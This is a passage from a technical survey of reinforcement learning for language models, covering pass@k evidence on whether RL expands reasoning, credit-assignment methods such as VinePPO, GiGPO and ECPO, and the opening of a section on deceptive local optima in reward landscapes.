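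*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case for sharpening. It compares models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

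In one run, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection:

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The success rate for a single attempt nearly tripled, while pass@256 fell by about five points, equivalent to some 43 problems.

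The trained models also solved few problems that their starting models had missed. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems. A trained version solved 19 of those 23 and none of the other seven. In a block of about 50 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, another trained model solved one problem that its starting model had missed and failed four that its starting model had solved.

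Lucky guesses could have inflated these results. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer about 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed problems that were easy to guess and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest remaining problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge clearly, and the trained model for four of six. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program must pass every test.

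Another check used *perplexity*, which is low when a model gives a text high probability. Under the base model, the trained model's solutions had about the same perplexity as the base model's own more typical solutions. This suggests that the base model could already readily produce such solutions, but the test covered only two problems.

By contrast, a model trained by supervised fine-tuning on solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 had clearly higher pass@k than its base model throughout the range of k tested. This fits the premise that reinforcement learning is limited by the answers the model samples, while supervised fine-tuning is not.

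The crossover did not always occur. Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms at pass@256. Three scored slightly above the base model on the 821 test problems, and all six did on MATH500, an easier set. The evidence that these runs added little to the range of solvable problems is therefore stronger than the evidence that reinforcement learning always reduces it. Most of the detailed experiments used eight rollouts per prompt. Using 32 improved pass@k at high $k$, but the base model still scored higher. The researchers left open whether much larger training runs would change the result.

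These experiments used open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters that were available by early 2025. Coverage depends on both the base model and the task, so the results do not establish a limit on what models can do in 2026.

### What a run of failures can establish

Much of this debate concerns problems that a model fails in every one of a fixed number of attempts. Setting the chance of $n$ failures in a row, $(1-p)^n$, to 5 per cent gives the highest success rate $p$ that is still compatible with them at 95 per cent confidence:

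$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

| Attempts, all failed | Highest compatible success rate |
|---|---|
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 256 | 1.2% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% |
| 16,384 | 0.018% |

A training run may draw far more samples per problem than a test of the base model does. If the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a test with 128 attempts has an 88 per cent chance of recording no success. A training run that visits the problem 300 times with 16 rollouts each time draws 4,800 samples, about five of which should succeed even if the model never improves. If the trained model later solves the problem reliably, training may appear to have created the ability when it actually found and reinforced a rare success.

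The limits in the table also apply to a single problem chosen in advance. If a model has a true success rate of 2.3 per cent on each of 1,000 problems, it would fail all 128 attempts on about 50 of them. A researcher who selects unsolved problems from a large collection will therefore include some that the model can occasionally solve, along with any that it cannot solve at all.

More attempts reduce the uncertainty but cannot remove it. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, point out that a softmax normally gives every possible answer some probability, however small. With unlimited attempts, almost any model would eventually solve every problem, so a claim about new ability must specify the number of attempts. Under one practical rule, used in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, a problem is newly solvable if the trained model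 solves it and the base model does not when both have the same large number of attempts.

Part of the disagreement is therefore about words. If training raises a success rate from one in a million to one in two, some researchers would call this sharpening because the base model already had some chance of producing the answer, while others would call it a new ability because nobody could have obtained the answer from the base model in practice.

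### How learning carries over to other problems

Since all prompts share the model's parameters, training on one can improve the model's answers to another. In the linear softmax model, suppose the correct answers to an easy problem and a hard one share a feature that the wrong answers lack, such as splitting the problem into cases. Training on the easy problem raises the feature's weight. If the weight rises by $10\beta$, the odds of a correct answer to either problem grow by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A success rate of one in a million on the hard problem then rises to about 2 per cent before any attempt at it has earned a reward.

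Real problems rarely share such a convenient feature. A later section on easier problems covers how much this kind of transfer helps in practice.

A related objection is that a hard problem may combine skills the model already has. Training can make each skill more reliable, so the model may begin to succeed at combinations it had almost never completed. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. They represented each solution as a tree whose branches were smaller calculations. After training, the model could handle puzzles with more numbers than it had trained on, and trees with new shapes. It learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and still had difficulty with trees that had most of their calculations on the right-hand side,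 differences that pass@k alone would not have revealed.

*Composition-RL* (2026) links existing problems so that the answer to one becomes part of the next. Training a four-billion-parameter model on two-part problems raised its average accuracy on three-part problems to 69.4 per cent, compared with 40.3 per cent after training on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78.4 and 58.5 per cent. These models could already solve many three-part problems, so the experiment shows transfer to longer chains more than it shows models learning to solve problems they could not solve before.

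In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a one-billion-parameter Llama model learned separate skills through supervised fine-tuning, then practised combining them through reinforcement learning. It scored 36.9 per cent on the zero-shot test, while a model fine-tuned directly on worked combinations scored 10.5 per cent. In a coding experiment in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), success on unseen combinations of skills rose from near zero to 60–70 per cent, but success on tasks with qualitatively new dynamics stayed near zero.

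*Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025) describes a model whose pretraining included two operations separately but never together. It scored zero on tasks that combined them, and GRPO did not help. When pretraining included even a limited number of combined examples, GRPO could improve the model's performance on these tasks.

*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a similar pattern for chains of algebra problems. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts brought large gains if earlier supervised training had included two-part chains. It brought no gains without those examples, even though the model had learned the individual skills. According to the paper, this conflicts with earlier work by Yuan and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills it already had.

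Differences in coverage could explain the conflict. A small model that has only performed one operation at a time may assign almost no probability to an answer that combines two. A few examples that combine operations could raise that probability enough for sampling to find a correct answer. Large pretrained models are trained on a lot of multi-step text, so they may rarely start so close to zero. This explanation is hard to check because measuring a starting probability near zero takes a very large number of samples.

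### Longer training and more rollouts

Problems the base model does not solve yield no successful samples at first, but after the first update the samples come from a different policy. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, using a small transformer that had to find paths through a network of 100 nodes. The transformer first learned from example paths between about a fifth of the connected node pairs.

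With a reward of 0 or 1 and no KL penalty, each policy gradient step is provably the same as supervised fine-tuning on the correct paths the model has just sampled. This supports the premise that training reinforces only sampled answers. But as the model improves, its samples can include correct paths absent from the original examples, and training then reinforces those too. Training can therefore take a model beyond its original data, but not necessarily beyond the base model's coverage, since a path missing from the examples may still have had some probability under the base model.

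*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that training has two phases. Early training makes already common answers more likely, which can narrow the range of problems the model solves. Prolonged training then makes better but rarer answers more likely, which widens the range again. If so, the fall in pass@256 that Yue and colleagues measured over 450 steps might have happened in the early phase.

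The best-known test of prolonged training is *ProRL* (2025), from NVIDIA. Its researchers took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions and trained it for thousands of steps. They used dynamic sampling, a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference model to keep it exploring. Wu and colleagues report that the NVIDIA team argued that the crossover appears only in specialised domains where base models are already well trained, and that reinforcement learning can substantially expand reasoning elsewhere.

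Wu and colleagues, who include several members of the ProRL team, compared the released models with their base model using up to 16,384 attempts per question. The second ProRL model solved 48 questions on which the base model never succeeded, but it failed on 175 that the base model could solve:

| Questions solved at least once by | Mathematics | Other tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 1,349 | 1,039 | 2,388 |
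| Only the trained model | 9 | 39 | 48 |
| Only the base model | 62 | 113 | 175 |
| Neither model | 127 | 666 | 793 |

Chance would produce some gains and some losses among questions with very low success rates, but it is unlikely to explain losses more than three times as large as the gains. Most of the gains were outside mathematics, which fits the ProRL researchers' argument, but most of the losses were too.

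Whether the base model caught up when given more attempts depended on the task. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, the first ProRL model was right 96 per cent of the time with one attempt and the base model 12 per cent, but both solved every question within 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, the trained model scored 28 per cent with one attempt and the base model 4 per cent, but with 1,024 attempts the base model scored 40 per cent and the trained model 30 per cent. On three other puzzles, the trained model kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested.

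The scoring programs rejected many of the base model's correct answers because of their formatting, for instance when it put spaces between the letters of a palindrome. ProRL had been trained on these kinds of puzzles and usually followed the expected format. Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and made the scoring more lenient, but ProRL's original evaluation had not made these changes. Some of ProRL's apparent gain may therefore have come from better formatting.

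Wu and colleagues also compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, using the same seven-billion-parameter base model and dataset. They gave each model 256 attempts per question on a set of olympiad problems. The fine-tuned model solved 49 questions that the base model had not and failed 25 that the base model had solved. For the model trained with reinforcement learning, these counts were 25 and 61. Training could therefore expand this base model's coverage of these problems, but this reinforcement learning run reduced it.

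Too few rollouts may be part of the reason. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, found that ProRL's performance levelled off after about 3,000 steps and that further training with 16 rollouts per prompt made it worse. When they continued with 512 rollouts per prompt, it began to improve again. Their explanation is that reinforcing the sampled answers can take probability away from correct answers that were not sampled, because probabilities must add up to 1. An answer with a probability of 1 per cent is missing from 85 per cent of groups of 16 rollouts, but from only 0.6 per cent of groups of 512.

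Liu and colleagues conclude that some apparent limits of reinforcement learning come from using too few rollouts. Using more rollouts works best for moderately rare answers. An answer with a probability of one in a million would still appear in only about one in 2,000 groups of 512 rollouts.

In *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on olympiad problems with 64 rollouts per prompt. After training, they sampled 1,024 answers to each test problem and found higher pass@k across a wide range of $k$. They credit both the different base model and the larger number of rollouts, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more.

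Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, found less progress with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They trained it on 3,000, 5,000 or 10,000 problems and tested it every 100 steps, and pass@128 on AIME 2025 did not rise steadily with any of these training sets. Their main experiments used eight rollouts per prompt, so the contrast with the run that used 64 is consistent with the explanation in *BroRL*. However, the models and training problems also differed, and a single problem changes the AIME 2025 score by over three points.

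In October 2026, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) described whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities as still under debate. A month earlier, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got right after training but had got wrong before it when always choosing its most likely next token. With random sampling, the untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts and succeeded on 23.5 per cent of single attempts, so it already covered these problems well. The study also found that short training mainly improved the format of the model's answers, while longer training added a modest gain in reasoning.

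## Delayed reward: deciding which steps earned the score

A model that succeeds often can still be hard to train if its score does not show which of its decisions were good. *Credit assignment* means working out which steps of a rollout caused its score. It becomes harder as more steps separate a decision from the reward.

Delay is a different problem from sparsity. A model that guesses a four-digit code in a single answer succeeds only about once in 10,000 attempts, so its reward is sparse, but it gets each score immediately. It makes only one decision, so when it succeeds, there is no doubt about what earned the reward. An agent that books train tickets might get 60 per cent of its bookings right, which gives it plenty of successes to learn from, but receive each score only after 40 clicks. Some of the clicks in a successful booking were probably mistakes.

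### Why one score for every step is right on average

As described earlier, GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. Let $a_t$ be the decision at step $t$, $s_t$ the state (everything in the rollout so far), $R$ the final score and $b$ the baseline for the prompt. The policy gradient then weights every decision by the same amount:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[(R-b)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

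On average, this treats each decision correctly. Let $Q(s_t,a_t)$ be the average final score after the model takes decision $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $V(s_t)$ the average before it decides. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\big(Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)\big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\big]$$

Averaging $R$ over everything that happens after the decision gives $Q$, and replacing the baseline $b$ with $V$ doesn't change the average update. If a decision has no effect on the result, $Q$ equals $V$ whatever the model chooses, and the average update is zero. But this is an average over many rollouts, and a real update uses only a few.

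### A task in which only the third decision matters

Suppose a task has ten decisions, each a choice between left and right. A rollout scores 1 if its third choice is left and 0 otherwise. At first, the model chooses each side half the time. If four of the eight rollouts in a group succeed, GRPO gives each success an advantage of 1 and each failure an advantage of −1.

The rule from Williams's example changes a decision's parameter by $\alpha$ times the advantage times $(y-0.5)$ for each rollout, where $y$ is 1 for left and 0 for right. At the third decision, all four successes went left and all four failures went right. Every rollout therefore raises the parameter by $0.5\alpha$, so the group's average update is also $0.5\alpha$.

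The seventh decision has no effect on the score. But suppose that, by chance, three of the four successes went left there and only one of the four failures did. The average update is then $0.25\alpha$, half as large as the useful one, and the model becomes more likely to go left at the seventh step. Each irrelevant decision has a 29 per cent chance of receiving an average update at least this large in either direction, so this will typically happen to two or three of the nine each time the model is updated.

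In general, the update to an irrelevant decision averages zero and has a standard deviation of $\alpha/(2\sqrt{G})$ for a group of $G$ rollouts. For a task with $n$ decisions, the combined size of the random updates relative to the useful one is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{G}}$$

| Decisions in the task | Noise relative to signal, 8 rollouts | Noise relative to signal, 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
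| 50 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| 200 | 5.0 | 1.8 |

To keep the ratio constant, the number of rollouts has to grow in proportion to the number of decisions.

The random updates do no harm in this task, because the other nine choices cannot affect the score. In real tasks, many decisions slightly affect the score. If going left raised the chance of success from 45 to 55 per cent, the average update in a group of eight would be $0.05\alpha$, while the typical random update would be about $0.18\alpha$, so most of what the model learned about that decision from one group would be noise.

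As in the ten-decision task, most steps in a model's solutions to competition problems changed its chance of success little or not at all, according to estimates in *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024). Agents have longer rollouts. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, an attempt can last 50 steps and produce more than 20,000 tokens. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, concluded that a single final score becomes less informative as the number of steps grows.

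### Learned value functions and discounting

The oldest remedy is to estimate $V$ directly. PPO does this with its value model, also called a *critic*. When no reward arrives along the way, the advantage of a step is the change in the prediction:

$$\delta_t=V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

At the last step, the actual score replaces $V(s_{t+1})$. In the ten-decision task, a perfect critic would predict 0.5 until the third decision and then either 1 or 0. The third decision would get an advantage of 0.5 or −0.5 and the other nine would get zero, so all the noise would disappear.

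Real critics make mistakes, so PPO usually blends their predictions with what actually happened. *Generalised advantage estimation* adds the later changes in the prediction to the current one, with weights that shrink at each step:

$$A_t=\delta_t+\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+\lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2}+\dots$$

If $\lambda$ is 0, the advantage depends entirely on the critic's next prediction. If $\lambda$ is 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and leave $R-V(s_t)$, which uses the true score but includes the noise from every later step.

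*Discounting* multiplies a reward by a factor $\gamma$ for each step of delay. If $\gamma$ is 0.95, a reward that comes 50 steps later counts for about 8 per cent of its value. This reduces the noise from distant events, but only by assuming that decisions closer to the reward matter more. In the ten-decision task with $\gamma$ at 0.9, the tenth decision, which had no effect, would get full credit for a success, while the third, which caused it, would get less than half.

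Kazemnejad and colleagues tested how well critics work on mathematics. They estimated the true value of each step in DeepSeekMath 7B's solutions by letting the model finish from that point 256 times. They then gave PPO's critic five possible next steps and checked whether it ranked the best one highest. For most of training, it did so about as often as random guessing would. The critic still scored well on a standard measure of fit, because a critic can do so by telling easy problems from hard ones, even if it cannot tell good steps from bad ones.

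### Extra rollouts from intermediate steps

VinePPO, the method that Kazemnejad and colleagues proposed, replaces the critic with sampling. A program can feed any partial solution back to a language model and let it continue, which is rarely possible in robotics. The method works as follows:

1. The model writes a complete solution, which the program splits into reasoning steps.
2. From the start of each step, the model writes $K$ separate continuations, nine by default.
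3. The average score of the continuations is the estimate of $V$ at that point.
4. The change in $V$ from one point to the next becomes the advantage of every token in the step between them.

If three of nine continuations started just before a step reach the right answer, and eight of nine started just after it do, the step's advantage is about 0.56. The continuations are used only to estimate values, and the model does not train on them directly.

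In the ten-decision task, all nine continuations from any point after the third decision would get the same score, so decisions four to ten would have an advantage of exactly zero. The advantages for the first two decisions would still typically be off by about 0.24, because nine continuations are too few to estimate a 50 per cent chance precisely.

VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO and GRPO when training models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on school and competition mathematics. Its lead was larger on the harder competition problems. Each update took up to five times as long as PPO's for the smaller model and twice as long for the larger one. But VinePPO needed so many fewer updates that it matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the total time with the smaller model and two-thirds with the larger. Using nine continuations worked better than using one or three.

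*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, notes that the number of extra continuations grows with both the length of the answer and $K$. It adds that feeding text back to a model can differ from resuming the original generation, so the estimates are unbiased only for the sampling procedure that produced them.

### Comparing actions taken in the same state

Extra rollouts suit mathematics better than web browsing or software work, where each continuation needs its own copy of the environment and may take many more steps. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces GiGPO, which instead compares actions within the rollouts already collected. Several attempts at the same task often pass through the same state, such as the same page of search results. GiGPO groups the actions taken from that state and compares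 what followed each one.

One of their examples comes from WebShop, a simulated online shop. In one rollout, the agent opens the second item on a page, sees that it is wrong, goes back, opens the first item and buys it successfully. In another, it clicks through to the next page and never finds the product. GiGPO compares the three actions by their discounted rewards. With $\gamma$ at 0.9 and the purchase one step after opening the right item, the calculation is:

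| Action on the results page | Discounted reward | Step advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Open the first item (right) | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Open the second item (wrong) | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| Go to the next page | 0 | −0.54 |

GRPO would give both clicks in the successful rollout the same advantage. GiGPO ranks the right click higher, but only because of the discount. The wrong click still gets a positive advantage because the agent later recovered from it.

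GiGPO adds the step advantage to the GRPO advantage for the whole rollout. Feng and colleagues tested it on ALFWorld and WebShop using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and groups of eight rollouts. Compared with GRPO, it raised success rates on ALFWorld by about 13 percentage points at both sizes. On WebShop, the better of its two versions gained 11 points with the smaller model and 9 with the larger. The step-level comparisons added about half a second to each six-minute update.

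GiGPO needs repeated states. Without them, its step advantages vanish and it becomes ordinary GRPO. In ALFWorld, over 65 per cent of states occurred more than once in a group, at first partly because the untrained agent kept looping. Matching can also group situations that look identical but offer different chances of success. For example, an ALFWorld agent may face the same closed fridge before and after washing the apple it needs.

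### Using the model to judge its own steps

A language model can also help to identify the important steps once it knows how the rollout ended. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, build on an older idea: an action deserves more credit if knowing that the attempt succeeded makes the action seem more likely. Their method, HCAPO, gives each action the value

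$$Q^{\text{H}}_t=\frac{h(a_t\mid s_t,s_{\text{final}})}{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}\;\gamma^{T-t}R$$

The numerator is the action's probability given the final outcome, the denominator is its probability without that information, and $T$ is the number of steps. To estimate the numerator, the training program adds the successful outcome to the prompt and measures the probability the model assigns to the action it took. This requires only a scoring pass over existing text and accounted for about 8 per cent of training time.

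The denominator is harder to obtain, so HCAPO replaces it with the average hindsight probability over all the steps in the rollout. This makes the estimate less faithful to the theory. Suppose the model gives an obvious action a probability of 0.95 with or without hindsight, and the rollout's average hindsight probability is 0.6. The true ratio is 1, but HCAPO's estimate is about 1.6. The method therefore partly rewards actions for being predictable.

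With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, HCAPO still had higher success rates than GRPO: 91.4 per cent versus 77.6 on ALFWorld, and 73.8 per cent versus 66.1 on WebShop. Its WebShop agents also took about six steps per task instead of eight, which is consistent with the method giving less credit to unnecessary actions.

Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Credit*, ask the model to name the important turns, then check its choices against other rollouts. A *turn* is one complete output from the model, such as a search query, after which the environment responds. Whenever the agent's history grows too long, the model writes a summary to replace it and cites the turns that supplied important evidence. The training program then looks for similar turns in the other rollouts for the same question and adjusts the advantages:

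- If at least two successful rollouts and no failed ones cite a turn, it gets a large increase in positive credit.
- If both successful and failed rollouts cite it, it gets no increase.
- If at least two failed rollouts and no successful ones cite it, it gets a larger penalty.

On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions with a fixed collection of documents, Qwen3-8B reached 40.6 per cent accuracy with Self-Credit and 27.7 per cent with GRPO. Qwen3-32B reached 47.0 and 33.3 per cent. Part of the gain came from the summaries. A method with summaries but no turn-level credit scored 32.1 per cent with the 8B model and 36.9 per cent with the 32B model, so turn-level credit added the remaining 8.5 and 10.1 points. The results are averages over three runs, but the test had only 83 questions, so 8.5 points is about seven questions.

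Relying on the model's own judgement, without the check against other rollouts, lowered accuracy to 28.9 per cent for the smaller model and 41.0 per cent for the larger. Keeping the check but choosing the turns at random lowered it to 32.5 and 38.6 per cent, respectively.

### Assigning credit by turn

An agent produces text token by token, but the environment responds only after each complete turn. In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined a critic's predictions during 2,048 rollouts of a search agent. In a typical rollout, about 90 per cent of the variation in predicted score was between turns rather than within them. This makes sense for a search agent, because its chance of success changes most when it sees new results.

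The difference in scale matters for how far credit travels. With $\lambda$ at 0.95 per token, the weight on a change in the prediction 500 tokens later is less than one in 100 billion, and a single turn can easily be that long. Ren and colleagues therefore apply generalised advantage estimation twice. One calculation treats each turn as a single step, with $\lambda$ at 0.8, so credit reaches back about five turns. The other works token by token within a turn. Their method, Multiscale Policy Optimization (MPO), combines the two:

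$$A_{t,i}=A^{\text{turn}}_t+\beta\big(A^{\text{intra}}_{t,i}-\overline{A}^{\,\text{intra}}_t\big)$$

Here $i$ is a token in turn $t$, and the bar marks the average over that turn. Subtracting the average lets the token-level part divide credit within a turn without changing the turn's total. MPO also applies PPO's correction for outdated rollouts to whole turns instead of single tokens.

The researchers trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, on research questions and on software tasks in which a program checks the end result. The table gives the success rate for a single attempt:

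| Method | BrowseComp-Plus, 4B | BrowseComp-Plus, 30B | Automation Bench, 4B | Automation Bench, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.3% | 41.8% | 4.3% | 5.0% |
| PPO | 40.9% | 45.2% | 11.7% | 14.2% |
| MPO | 48.1% | 50.3% | 13.3% | 15.0% |

PPO's critic gave it a clear advantage on Automation Bench, where PPO did almost three times as well as GRPO. The poor results for critics in the VinePPO experiments may therefore not carry over to agents. A critic may be able to detect that a search has found the right document even if it can't rank two lines of algebra.

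Assigning different credit to tokens within a turn also helped. With $\beta$ at 0, so that every token in a turn got the same advantage, the smaller model scored 41.8 per cent on BrowseComp-Plus instead of 48.1. Results were slightly worse when turn-level credit reached further back or less far. But each setting had only one training run, and the reported scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so small differences between settings could be due to chance.

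### When finer credit misleads

A group of eight rollouts has only eight final scores, however finely a method divides them among steps, so comparisons at a single step rest on very few observations. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can mislead GiGPO. In one ALFWorld state, six of the seven rollouts that took action A succeeded, while the only rollout that took action B happened to succeed, giving B the higher success rate.

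Without discounting, the average score in this state is 0.875. Before any rescaling, action B gets an advantage of 0.125, while action A's average advantage is −0.018. Training therefore pushes the model from A towards B based on a single attempt at B. If every success rate was considered equally likely beforehand, the estimated success rates would now be 78 per cent for A and 67 per cent for B.

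The problem grows during training. As the model improves, it settles on one action in most states and tries the others only occasionally, so more comparisons are between a common action and a rare one. Li and colleagues found that the share of states with this imbalance rose from 9 to 28 per cent. GiGPO's reward also swung up and down late in training. A later section describes agents whose training collapses altogether.

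Their alternative, Evidence-Calibrated Policy Optimization (ECPO), makes two changes. It moves the estimate for each action towards the average for its state, and moves it further when the action has fewer observations:

$$\text{adjusted estimate}=m+\frac{n}{n+\kappa}\,(g-m)$$

Here $n$ is the number of times the model took the action in that state, $g$ is the average result of the action, $m$ is the average result for the state, and $\kappa$ is 2. ECPO also gives a state less weight when results vary mainly among rollouts that took the same action, since the choice of action then explains little of the variation.

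In the example, the formula narrows B's lead over A from 0.14 to 0.06, but ECPO then divides by the spread of the estimates, which cancels the reduction. The weighting has a much larger effect. Only 2 per cent of the variation in this state lies between the two actions, so the basic formula cuts the state's step-level credit to about 2 per cent of its former size. On ALFWorld as a whole, each change alone raised the smaller model's success rate by about two points over GiGPO, and together they raised it by five.

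Success rates on the two shared benchmarks show how the methods compare:

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8% | 77.6% | 56.8% | 66.1% |
| PPO | 54.4% | 80.4% | 51.5% | 68.7% |
| GiGPO, dividing by the standard deviation | 86.7% | 90.8% | 65.0% | 72.8% |
| GiGPO, without the division | 86.1% | 90.2% | 67.4% | 75.2% |
| HCAPO | 87.0% | 91.4% | 68.5% | 73.8% |
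| ECPO | 92.7% | 91.9% | 71.9% | 74.7% |

All the step-level methods clearly beat GRPO. The differences among them are small for the larger model, and many are within the variation between training runs. Tan and colleagues and Li and colleagues both compared their methods with the version of GiGPO that divides by the standard deviation. The version without that division scored higher on WebShop with the larger model than either HCAPO or ECPO.

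More rollouts also reduced the noise. With the smaller model on ALFWorld, GiGPO's success rate rose from 71.9 per cent with groups of four to 90.6 per cent with groups of ten. ECPO still led by about four points with groups of ten.

Step-level credit seems to work best when combined with the score for the whole rollout. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared them on ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Step-level credit alone reached 84.6 per cent, whole-rollout credit alone 85.9, and an equal mixture 93.1. The paper's own method, which gives step-level credit more weight where the model's response was more surprising, reached 96.9 per cent at the best checkpoint of a single run. Shuffling these weights among the steps of each rollout lowered the result to 88.5 per cent, which is worse than the equal mixture.

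GiGPO's gains did not carry over consistently to harder search tasks. In experiments by Yin and colleagues, it beat GRPO on BrowseComp-Plus with the 32-billion-parameter model but scored slightly lower with the smaller one. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web research, a small Gemma model scored 23.4 per cent before training, 34.3 after GRPO and 13.3 after GiGPO. On BrowseComp-Plus, the GiGPO agents also stopped searching sooner than the GRPO agents. Discounting may have contributed, since it favours actions that lead to a reward quickly, and thorough research takes many turns.

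### Why dividing up a score cannot create one

None of these methods solves sparse reward. In an all-fail group, every action in every repeated state leads to a reward of zero, so GiGPO has no differences to learn from. HCAPO multiplies the final reward by a ratio, and Self-Credit multiplies the rollout's advantage by a weight, so both products are zero.

VinePPO can sometimes escape this because it draws many more samples, and one of its extra continuations may succeed from a promising intermediate step even though all the original rollouts failed. A critic can also give useful advantages in an all-fail group if it has learned from successes on other prompts. But if no rollout or continuation succeeds on any prompt, the critic learns to predict zero everywhere and VinePPO's estimates are all zero too. Prakash and Buvanesh found that VinePPO failed in this way on star graphs, a path-finding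 task described in a later section. Rewards for intermediate steps, also covered later, can help in such cases because they add information about which steps are good.

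## Deceptive local optima: when a mediocre answer draws training away from a better one

Training can also go wrong when the model earns plenty of reward and it is clear what earned it. If a mediocre answer is common and the best answer is rare, training can make the mediocre answer dominant before the model has sampled the best one often. The average reward rises the whole time, so the problem doesn't show in the training curve.

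### From genetic algorithms to deceptive games

The idea comes from research on genetic algorithms, which keep the best candidate solutions and recombine them. In the 1980s David Goldberg described *deceptive problems*, in which the parts that score best on average are not in the best solution. Suppose the string 11 scores 1, 00 scores 0.9, 01 scores 0.5 and 10 scores 0. Strings that start with 0 average 0.7 and strings that start with 1 average 0.5, so selection favours a first digit of 0 even though the best string starts with 1.

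Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley later studied the problem with simulated robots in a maze. They scored each robot's controller by how close the robot finished to the exit. In their hard maze, some dead ends lay close to the exit, and the real route first led away from the exit, so evolution favored controllers that ended in the dead ends. Their alternative, *novelty search*, ignored the distance and rewarded robots for ending up somewhere new. It solved the hard maze far more often.

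In *"Superstition" in the Network* (2019), Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues tested deep reinforcement learning on deceptive games, which they define as games whose rewards lead away from the best policy. Their definition excludes games that give players false information, so "deceptive" describes the rewards, and a model caught in a deceptive local optimum isn't necessarily lying.

They trained five agents on each game with A2C, which uses a learned critic, as PPO does. In DeceptiCoins, the agent chooses between a nearby path with a few coins and a more distant path with more coins, and cannot switch after entering. The agents learned the better path in the smallest level and usually in the next. In the largest level they settled on the nearby path and scored 2 points, while the best planning program scored 4. The choice was the same in every level, but the longer walk made the better path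 harder to find by chance.

In Flower, a flower is worth more the longer it grows, up to 10 points. The agents' scores rose while they learned where the flowers were, then fell as they became quick enough to pick each flower before it had grown. The agents averaged 229 points, compared with 605 for the best planning program.

In another game, Invest, an agent could pay coins to one of three bankers and get more back after a delay. Untrained agents did this by accident and scored fairly well, but during training they learned to avoid the immediate loss, and their scores dropped. All five eventually learned to use one banker. After each payment they ran to a far corner of the board and waited, apparently because the money tended to arrive at about the time they got there. This error of credit assignment is the "superstition" in the paper's title.

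### An exact definition

Take a single prompt, and let $m$ be a mediocre answer, $y^\star$ the best answer and $V$ the average reward under the current policy. The mediocre answer is a deceptive local optimum, for a particular starting policy and training method, if

$$V<r(m)<r(y^\star)$$

and training makes $m$ more likely while making $y^\star$ less likely. An "answer" here can also be a whole class of behaviour, such as every program that returns its input unchanged.

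It may seem odd that training could make the best answer less likely, since that answer has the largest advantage. The reason lies in the softmax function. When every answer has its own logit, the policy gradient raises the logit of answer $y$ at the rate $\pi(y)A(y)$, its probability times its advantage. The relative rate of change in the best answer's probability is then

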